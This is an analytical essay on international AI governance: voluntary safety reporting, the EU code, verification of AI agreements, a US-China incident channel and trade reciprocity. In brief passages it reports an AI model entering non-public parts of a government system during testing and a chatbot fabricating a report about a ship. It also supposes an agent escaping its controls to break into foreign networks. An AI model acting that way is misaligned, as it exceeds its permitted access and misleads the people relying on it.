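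The lack of checks also makes silence uninformative. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can easily prove their quality, nearly all of them will. Suppose ten AI companies have safety practices that deserve scores from 1 to 10, and customers assume that a silent company is average, 5.5. Companies scoring 6 to 10 would disclose. The average of the silent ones would fall to 3, so companies scoring 4 and 5 would disclose as well, and so on until only the worst was silent. The argument fails if a company scoring 2 can write a report that looks like a 9. Customers then learn little from a report or from Meta's failure to file one.

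Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports published by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how it did it. The Brookings Institution, which published the work, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so the criticism of large companies is unlikely to come from hostility to them.

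The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's system. A customer couldn't have told from the reports whether OpenAI or Microsoft tested its models more thoroughly.

Some of the large developers linked to safety policies and model documentation they had already published. Smaller organisations had less to link to and tended to answer the questions directly. As a result, the framework has probably added little to public knowledge of the few firms that might pose severe risk, and more to knowledge of firms that pose little such risk.

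The OECD's own assessment was more favourable. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which Perset and Fialho Esposito based on 20 of the first reports, found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The reports also showed the OECD that few organisations apart from some large firms used watermarks or similar tools to show where content came from, according to a summary by the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY. A reported gap like this is more believable than a reported achievement, because companies have little reason to invent shortcomings.

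The second version has made answers easier to count. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, as OECD staff describe in *Inside AI risk management*. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of these have specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees. The organisations volunteered to report and described their own practices, so these practices may well be less common among all companies that use agents.

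There is also little sign that outsiders use the reports to make decisions. Bogen and colleagues found benefits inside the reporting organisations, which had to work out who was responsible for what and sometimes found gaps. These benefits are real but modest, and they don't depend on anyone else reading the reports. They suggest that governments could favour companies with good reports when buying AI systems, which would give companies a reason to write better ones. About half of their survey respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Awareness among ordinary customers is probably lower, since the survey recruited people through LinkedIn and professional mailing lists.

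Some governments want information about AI risk that depends less on how companies describe themselves. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but nobody set a timetable. An incident is harder to describe favourably than a policy, but governments may still rely on developers to report incidents, since developers will often be the first to know about them.

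### The EU's code of practice

A company can also decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it must still comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce serious risks. A provider that signs can show that it complies by following the code, and the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether it does. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. A signatory can also opt out of a chapter, but then it can't rely on the code to show compliance with that part of the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

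This gave companies a practical reason to sign. MLex (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI were among the first to sign, although xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral and xAI have never filed a Hiroshima report. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro.

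The Commission gave signatories what the law firm Bristows called an informal grace period, which ended on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and test models itself, so officials could ask a signatory for the results of any safety test it describes.

But outsiders see much less of what the Commission receives. The Hiroshima reports are public but unchecked, while EU officials can check what providers tell them but keep much of it confidential. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80% of the questions in the second Hiroshima version touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partly. If companies reused their EU evidence to answer the overlapping questions, the public would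 get answers based on material that a regulator could inspect.

California's SB 53 does more to combine the two. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical incidents to the state, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* Neither law is an international agreement, and each works because a government can enforce it in court. Neoliberal institutionalism is about how states can cooperate without a government above them to enforce their agreements.

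### Whether weak reporting regimes grow stronger

Defenders of the Hiroshima framework can point out that other reporting regimes also started with vague, unchecked answers. The Carbon Disclosure Project began in the early 2000s as a voluntary questionnaire on greenhouse gas emissions. Over time, companies got used to measuring their emissions for investors who requested the data, and the EU and California later made much of this reporting compulsory. Demanding audits and numbers at the start might have left the project with very few participants. The OECD could have faced the same problem with the Hiroshima framework, since companies were free to ignore it.

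The Global Network Initiative is a closer parallel because it deals with technology companies. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo joined human rights groups, academics and investors in 2008 to set standards for handling government demands for censorship and user data. Members agreed to let independent assessors review their conduct, and the initiative published the results for the three companies in January 2014. It still publishes assessments, and *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) discusses the latest. So a voluntary body can have its members' conduct checked without a law requiring it.

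People remember these examples because they lasted, and nobody keeps a list of questionnaires that companies stopped answering. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported to the OECD in 2025 hadn't reported again by 19 November 2026, although the OECD's rules call for a report every 12 months. The Global Network Initiative planned independent review from the start but took five years to publish the first results, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

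Reporting also improves faster when someone needs the information. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reports of cyberattacks to specific public purposes. Bogen and colleagues found that companies reporting under the Hiroshima process were often unsure who their audience was, and recommended that the OECD specify it. They also wanted companies to state which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who the auditor was and what they found. The OECD could ask for this without doing any audits itself, and companies without an outside audit would have to leave that section blank.

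## Learning what a rival state is doing

A government can learn little about a rival's secret AI projects from scientific panels and company questionnaires. This ignorance can block an agreement that both sides would have honoured, because neither can tell that the other is sincere.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state got 3 points if both held back, 1 if both raced, and 0 if it alone held back. Suppose A intends to keep an agreement but thinks B would cheat with probability *b*. Signing then gives A an expected 3(1 − *b*) points, compared with 1 for continuing to race, so A will sign only if *b* is below 2/3. If A and B each think the other is 75% likely to cheat, neither will sign, even if both would have kept the agreement.

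States find it harder to agree on terms when they don't know a rival's capabilities. Suppose Washington believes Chinese developers are a year behind and offers a freeze that would suit a country in that position. If the real gap is three months, Beijing will reject the offer. It can insist that the gap is small, but it would insist on the same thing if it were a year behind. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes this problem, in which states know their own strength and have reasons to misrepresent it. Beijing could prove its point by showing the Americans its best unreleased model, but that would give away what the model can do.

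### What an alarm is worth

Better information helps only if it is good enough to change a decision. Suppose state A thinks there is a 30% chance that state B is cheating on an agreement. A's inspectors raise an alarm in 80% of cases where B cheats and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. Out of 100 cases, B cheats in 30, and the inspectors catch 24 of them. B is honest in the other 70, and the inspectors raise a false alarm in 7. So 24 of the 31 alarms are real, and an alarm should raise A's estimate of the chance of cheating from 30% to 77%. Only 6 of the 69 cases without an alarm involve cheating, so if there is no alarm, A's estimate should fall to 9%.

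| Violations caught | False alarms | Belief after an alarm | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 50% | 30% | 42% | 23% |

With the payoffs above, A should leave the agreement once it is more than 67% sure that its rival is cheating. One alarm from the better monitor is enough to pass that threshold, but one alarm from the weaker monitor leaves A suspicious and still better off staying. If the weaker monitor's errors are independent, it would have to raise four alarms in a row to make A as sure as one alarm from the better monitor does. At one reading every three months, that would take a year, and slow detection makes cheating more tempting.

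The better monitor could also make possible the agreement that A and B refused to sign. If inspectors visited during a trial period and raised no alarm, A's belief would fall from 75% to 40%, which is low enough for A to sign. If the weaker monitor raised no alarm, A's belief would fall only to 68%, which is slightly too high for A to sign.

States that trust each other should handle alarms differently. If A starts with only a 5% suspicion of B, an alarm from the better monitor raises it to 30%. Most such alarms are therefore false, so A should ask B for an explanation before doing anything drastic. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 partly for this purpose, and its delegates privately discussed suspected breaches of arms control treaties.

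### Where the information comes from

The easiest source of information about a state's activities is the state itself. Ronald Mitchell argued in *Sources of Transparency* (1998) that governments are much more willing to report data for judging whether a treaty is working than data that would reveal their own breaches. A ministry might therefore share statistics on AI accidents but is unlikely to report its own illegal training run.

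Mitchell also found, in a 1994 study of oil pollution, that a treaty's rules can make violations easier or harder to see. Governments first limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching. Later rules required tankers to have equipment such as separate ballast tanks. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and nearly all the tankers had them. By the same logic, a limit on the number of chips in a building should be easier to monitor than a limit on what researchers may study.

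Treaty members can also rely on complaints from victims of a violation. Xinyuan Dai's *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002) attributes the choice between central monitoring and such complaints partly to whether victims can easily detect violations. In trade, an exporter who meets an illegal tariff notices it at once and has good reason to tell its government. Some AI incidents would also have victims who could detect them. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. The operator of such a service may find traces of an intrusion in its own records. A secret training run has no victim until someone uses the model, so no one would complain before then.

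Inspectors can look for violations that have no immediate victims, but they have to know where to look. In 1992 North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated plutonium only once. The false declaration was useful because inspectors could compare it with their samples, which pointed to several occasions. American satellite images then helped them identify two sites that might hold waste from the undeclared separations, and the agency showed the images to its governing board in February 1993. But good information did not produce compliance. North Korea refused access to the sites and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

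Governments often hesitate to share satellite images, because a rival can work out from them what the satellites can see. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma, and argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that an international organisation can ease it by receiving intelligence in confidence and protecting it, as the IAEA learned to do. The same applies to companies that could expose a breach only by revealing trade secrets. Carnegie and Carson also found a reason to keep some violations quiet, since governments that learn cheating is common may decide that restraint is pointless and start cheating too.

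The international AI bodies founded since 2023 have relied mostly on self-reports and published research. The Network's members test models together, but they choose the models openly and do not search one another's countries for hidden ones.

### When monitoring reveals too much

Inspectors who can verify that a state is keeping its promise may also learn how to attack it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), regard this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without endangering the inspected state, and often no level of monitoring does both. They found evidence of this problem in the interwar arms races, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991. Iraqi officials feared that UN weapons inspectors would help the United States target the regime. They had some reason to, since American newspapers reported in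 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen in on Iraqi communications.

An agreement can fail this way in the earlier example. Suppose A is again 75% sure that B would cheat, and its monitor gives false alarms 10% of the time. If the monitor raises no alarm, A's belief will fall below 2/3 only if the monitor catches more than 40% of violations. Mutual restraint gives B 3 points instead of 1, a gain of 2. Suppose a monitor that caught every violation would expose secrets worth 6 points to B, and a weaker monitor would expose proportionally less. At a catch rate of 40%, B would lose 2.4 points, more than it gains from restraint, so it would refuse. If complete monitoring exposed only 4 points' worth of secrets, B would lose 1.6 points at that rate, and the two states could agree on any rate between 40% and 50%.

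B would refuse even though it had nothing to hide about its compliance, and A might well take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

### Which features of AI help and which hurt

Large data centres are the most visible part of AI development. They need a lot of power and cooling, and satellites can photograph them. Cold War negotiators built agreements around what satellites could see. For example, the 1972 SALT accord limited missile launchers partly because each side could count the other's silos from space.

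The most detailed AI proposal of this type comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Members would track new chips from the few factories that make them, and look for existing ones through purchase records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building.

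The limit of 16 chips is strict to keep small clusters from reaching the banned level quickly. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly five years to reach it. But they would pass the lower threshold in about 18 days, so a small hidden cluster could still do training that was supposed to be monitored.

A photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing. The same chips can serve a chatbot to millions of customers or train a new model for cyberattacks. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread through both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely at many places and will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI seems to meet both conditions.

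Verification is also difficult because a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are easy to copy. Inspectors who watch a government delete a model cannot be sure that no copy exists elsewhere, whereas if they watch it cut up a missile, they know it has one fewer. A dishonest inspector with access to the weights could also leave with a working copy of the model, which is not a risk when inspecting missiles.

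Algorithmic improvements are even harder to monitor, because researchers can develop them without a large building. Scher and colleagues would ban some research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information, that changes in how developers build AI could make the agreement less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

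Some researchers are trying to make monitoring less revealing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. A sealed device might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. In the example above, this could reduce B's potential loss from 6 points to 4. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools, and each government would need to trust a device that its rival might have tampered with.

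### From Geneva to New York

The United States and China have not tried anything like this. Their official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them near San Francisco the previous November. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although other agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, so neither delegation would have learned much about the other country's models.

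Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026, where they agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments. A Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. By July, officials were planning talks for September, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. One source said China would spend about a month deciding which ministries to send, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters.

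At the trade talks in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng's delegation that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides left chip controls off the agenda. China did not answer immediately but agreed within the week. Both governments called the November exchange the "next" one, so they apparently counted New York as the first.

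Two days before the New York meeting, CNN had reported a near miss that illustrated the case for a channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts that American military analysts used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the spring, during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot generated a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

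Huxiu infers from the dates that the story led to the agreement, although neither government has linked them. Officials had been planning the talks since at least July, so the story can at most have added urgency. The story does show that AI can make monitoring worse, because the chatbot raised a false alarm about a rival. An incident channel would have helped little before the boarding, because the Americans did not yet know they had made a mistake.

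### What happened in November

The September text left the details for later. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said that time had been short and that the two sides would discuss specifics in November, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which carries an article by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article suggests that the two sides first agree on a classification of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if a government failed to report. These points cover most of what a working channel would need. But when a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the dialogue, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to an unnamed "competent department", Wallstreetcn reported.

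Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list the work on testing or human control.

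A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to be reported, or what steps would follow a report. They had not published a separate date for the exchange either. Part of the difficulty is political. Huxiu describes a dispute over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, in which China insists on equal terms so that Washington cannot define the threshold alone.

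Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as one area for cooperation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent afterwards singled out an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue or progress on the channel.

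So it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and officials may have met privately or treated the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published its results. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The hotline and the accident convention

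Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original hotline was a teleprinter link. After messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line. They specified its cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end, and each promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line opened that August.

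After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. An AI channel could prevent a similar misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's agent escaped its controls and broke into Chinese computers. A prompt warning would make Beijing less confident that it was under attack, provided that Beijing did not expect a real attacker to send the same message.

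The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is closer to what the September agreement seems to promise. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted the accident only two days later, once workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention in September 1986. It requires a state to notify others of an accident that may send significant radiation across a border, and lists the details to provide.

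| | 1963 hotline | 1986 convention | AI channel, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Operators in each capital | A contact point reachable at all hours | Not public |
| When to send a message | In an emergency, as leaders judge | When an accident may have significant effects abroad | Not public |
| What follows | Not specified | Details of the accident, and prompt answers to further questions where reasonable | Not public |

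The hotline worked without a reporting threshold, so the AI channel could also work despite the missing definition if leaders use it only in emergencies. The definition matters more if they want routine reports. The lack of staff would be a problem in either case. Even a staffed line may go unanswered. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

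Nuclear accidents are also easier for other states to detect than AI incidents. A government that hides a large release of radiation can expect its neighbours' instruments to expose it, so it loses little by admitting the accident early. Many AI failures, however, would stay inside one company's computers. The convention leaves states free to decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and military AI projects are likely to be just as hard to bring under a reporting agreement.

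### Whether governments would use the channel

A government that reports an incident reveals that its safeguards failed, and perhaps what its models can do. Suppose this does the government 2 points of harm, while a rival that mistook the incident for an attack would do it 100 points of harm. If the rival has a 10% chance of noticing the incident, and a 50% chance of misreading it once noticed, the expected harm from staying silent is 5 points, so the government does better to report. If the rival has only a 2% chance of noticing, the expected harm from silence falls to 1 point, and the government will keep quiet.

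States are therefore likely to use the channel mainly to report incidents that the other side might have discovered anyway. Those reports could still prevent a war. But a state that was secretly breaking an agreement would have no reason to report itself, so the channel cannot replace the monitor in the earlier example.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubts that the channel is ready even for emergencies. According to EconoTimes, he objects that the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond, so either could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This would limit the harm from exposing information to a rival, but Chan warns that distrust could get in the way.

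Three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, value the talks partly for the routine they could create, as they argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization sees the working-level contacts agreed in September as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. If he is right, the officials who staff the channel matter more than the summits where leaders announce it.

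In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), some former American officials support the talks because they think the meetings could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Coe and Vaynman expect a state to protect this information. If Chinese officials also see the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China, they will probably send delegates with little to reveal.

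## Specific and diffuse reciprocity between states on AI

A government that gives something up for an AI agreement, such as information about its models, will usually want something in return. In *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), Keohane argued that scholars used "reciprocity" for two different arrangements. In both, each party's conduct is contingent on what others have done, and what it gives is at least roughly equivalent to what it gets.

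In specific reciprocity, named parties exchange concessions of equal value, each conditional on the other, so they need concessions they can measure. In diffuse reciprocity, a member contributes to a group and expects a rough balance over time. Its cooperation depends on whether the group as a whole keeps working, and members need some shared sense of obligation because nobody tracks what each one gives and receives. Keohane took the idea partly from the sociologist Peter Blau, who distinguished economic from social exchange. A shopper pays a stated price and doesn't need to trust the shopkeeper, while someone who helps a neighbour move house expects a favour some day but doesn't demand payment.

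Keohane's main example is trade. Suppose the United States cuts its tariff on Brazilian coffee, and Brazil cuts its tariff on American wheat in return. If the United States follows the conditional form of most-favoured-nation treatment, as it did until 1923, Colombia, which also sells coffee, gets the lower tariff only if it offers a concession of its own. Under the unconditional form, Colombia gets the lower tariff at once and owes no specific concession in return.

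The unconditional form avoids much bargaining, but it also lets Colombia wait for other countries to make concessions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 combined the two forms. Governments usually bargained over each product with its main supplier, then extended the result to every member. Most of the benefit went to countries that had made concessions in return, so countries had less to gain by waiting.

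### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, and each match lasted 200 rounds. Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. Anatol Rapoport had submitted the program, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again.

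Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it never cheats first. It won by getting other programs to cooperate. A program that cheats it once gains 2 points, but *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that, to restore cooperation, the program has to give back that gain by cooperating for a round while tit for tat retaliates.

The result depended partly on which programs were entered. Axelrod calculated that a more lenient program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second.

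### One misreading can start a feud

The programs in these tournaments always knew what the other player had done, but governments sometimes won't. Suppose states A and B both play tit for tat and have held back from racing for years, until A's analysts mistake one of B's ordinary data centres for a secret training site. A races in the next round. In the round after that, B races in reply, while A returns to restraint because it has just seen B hold back. They keep taking turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave both racing.

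In the long run, the players spend equal time in all four outcomes, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points, instead of 3. Making mistakes rarer delays the first feud but doesn't change this average, provided that each side is as likely to mistake restraint for racing as the reverse.

Grim trigger does even worse, because one misreading ends cooperation permanently. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared permanent with limited retaliation in simulations where players made occasional mistakes. As the games got longer, payoffs fell sharply under permanent retaliation but stayed fairly stable under limited retaliation.

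One repair is generous tit for tat, which forgives some defections at random. If a player forgives too often, the other side gains by cheating. Suppose each side misreads the other 10% of the time. Cheating once gains 2 points and raises the chance of retaliation from 10% to 90%. Retaliation takes 3 points from the cheat, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. If the victim forgives a share *g* of the defections it sees, the expected loss falls to 2.4(1 − *g*), which exceeds the 2-point gain only if *g* is below one in six. The table repeats this calculation for other error rates, ignoring any discount on future points.

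| Chance of misreading | Average wait for the first mistake | Tit for tat, average score | Most it can safely forgive | Generous version, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 rounds | 2.25 | 32% | 2.98 |
| 10% | 5 rounds | 2.25 | 17% | 2.69 |
| 30% | 2 rounds | 2.25 | Nothing | None possible |

At a 30% error rate, cheating raises the chance of retaliation only from 30% to 70%, an expected loss of 1.2 points, which doesn't deter a gain of 2. So a state with poor information has the most need to forgive, but also the least room to do so without encouraging cheating. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) also found that players were much less likely to settle into cooperation at higher error rates. Fear of a decisive end to the race makes cheating even harder to deter. With the *d* of 0.784 used earlier, the expected loss from cheating at a 10% error rate drops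 from 2.4 to 1.9, which is less than the gain of 2, so even unforgiving tit for tat fails to deter it.

The other repair is contrite tit for tat, in which a player who has defected by accident accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn, and the feud ends. But the players have to know who was at fault, and *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that the strategy relies on public information about each player's standing.

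Contrition and generosity suit different AI incidents. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could admit it through the new incident channel and accept a limited penalty. If Chinese analysts wrongly concluded that the United States was hiding a training run, Washington would have nothing to be contrite about and would see the penalty as an attack. Only generosity, or a finding by a third party both sides trust, would stop the resulting feud.

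### Chips for minerals

The United States and China have practised specific reciprocity for years, mostly by retaliating against each other. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America report, traces much of the exchange.

| Date | American move | Chinese move |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tighter limits on exports of chip technology | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
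| April 2025 | New tariffs on most trading partners | Export controls on seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Export restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Wider controls on rare earths |
| June 2026 | More Chinese companies on a Pentagon blacklist | Export controls on 10 American companies and a ban on government purchases from 46 |

The exchange escalated quickly in 2025. By mid-April, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. Both fell in May. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October, each side suspended some of its measures for a year.

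China's replies in 2026 were more measured. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) calls the June measures largely symbolic, although they hit MP Materials, which runs the only active rare earth mine in the United States. In August, China answered further American restrictions with controls on drone exports and a security review of imported printers, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

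The American and Chinese governments don't always agree on what counts as a hostile move. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report in November. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

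Sources also disagree about how much distillation has harmed the United States. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington responded by tightening controls on chip exports, Beijing would regard as an unprovoked attack what Washington considered a fair response to theft.

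### The week of the Shenzhen summit

*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the Busan truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. By November, both sides were unhappy with it. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that on 6 November American officials told Vice-Premier He Lifeng that China must meet its commitments on rare earths and farm purchases, while the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about American restrictions.

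Ten days later, as Trump set off for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a new chip rule. Companies now need a licence to ship the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Data centres anywhere in the world also need one to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, as *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for some of this access at 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies can still rent capacity inside the United States.

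China's foreign ministry said the rule broke the two leaders' consensus. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. The US Commerce Department said it was only preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions. Because the bargain was unwritten, there was no text to settle whether closing a loophole counted as a new restriction, or whether slow mineral shipments had already broken the deal.

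The rule may have been a response to pressure at home rather than to China's latest conduct. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department faced that pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. In a 1986 review in International Organization of Axelrod's work, Joanne Gowa argued that his approach understates domestic politics, and so makes his advice look more useful to governments than it is. A state playing tit for tat will punish a rival even for a decision driven by domestic politics.

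China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports end on 27 November. Instead, on the 24th, it extended the suspension for two months. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. China may therefore have been forgiving the chip rule or keeping its threat for the next negotiation, and an American official could not have told which from the extension alone. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20% on China.

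### What would count as an equal concession on AI safety

Bessent said in November that he wanted relations with China to rest on "balance and reciprocity", ChinaTechNews reported. In trade, the two governments can put numbers on this. They have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. In September, Bessent said China was keeping this promise but falling short on other farm products, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. The rare earth commitment is much harder to check because the White House wants shipments to return to "appropriate levels", and the two governments could easily dispute what that means.

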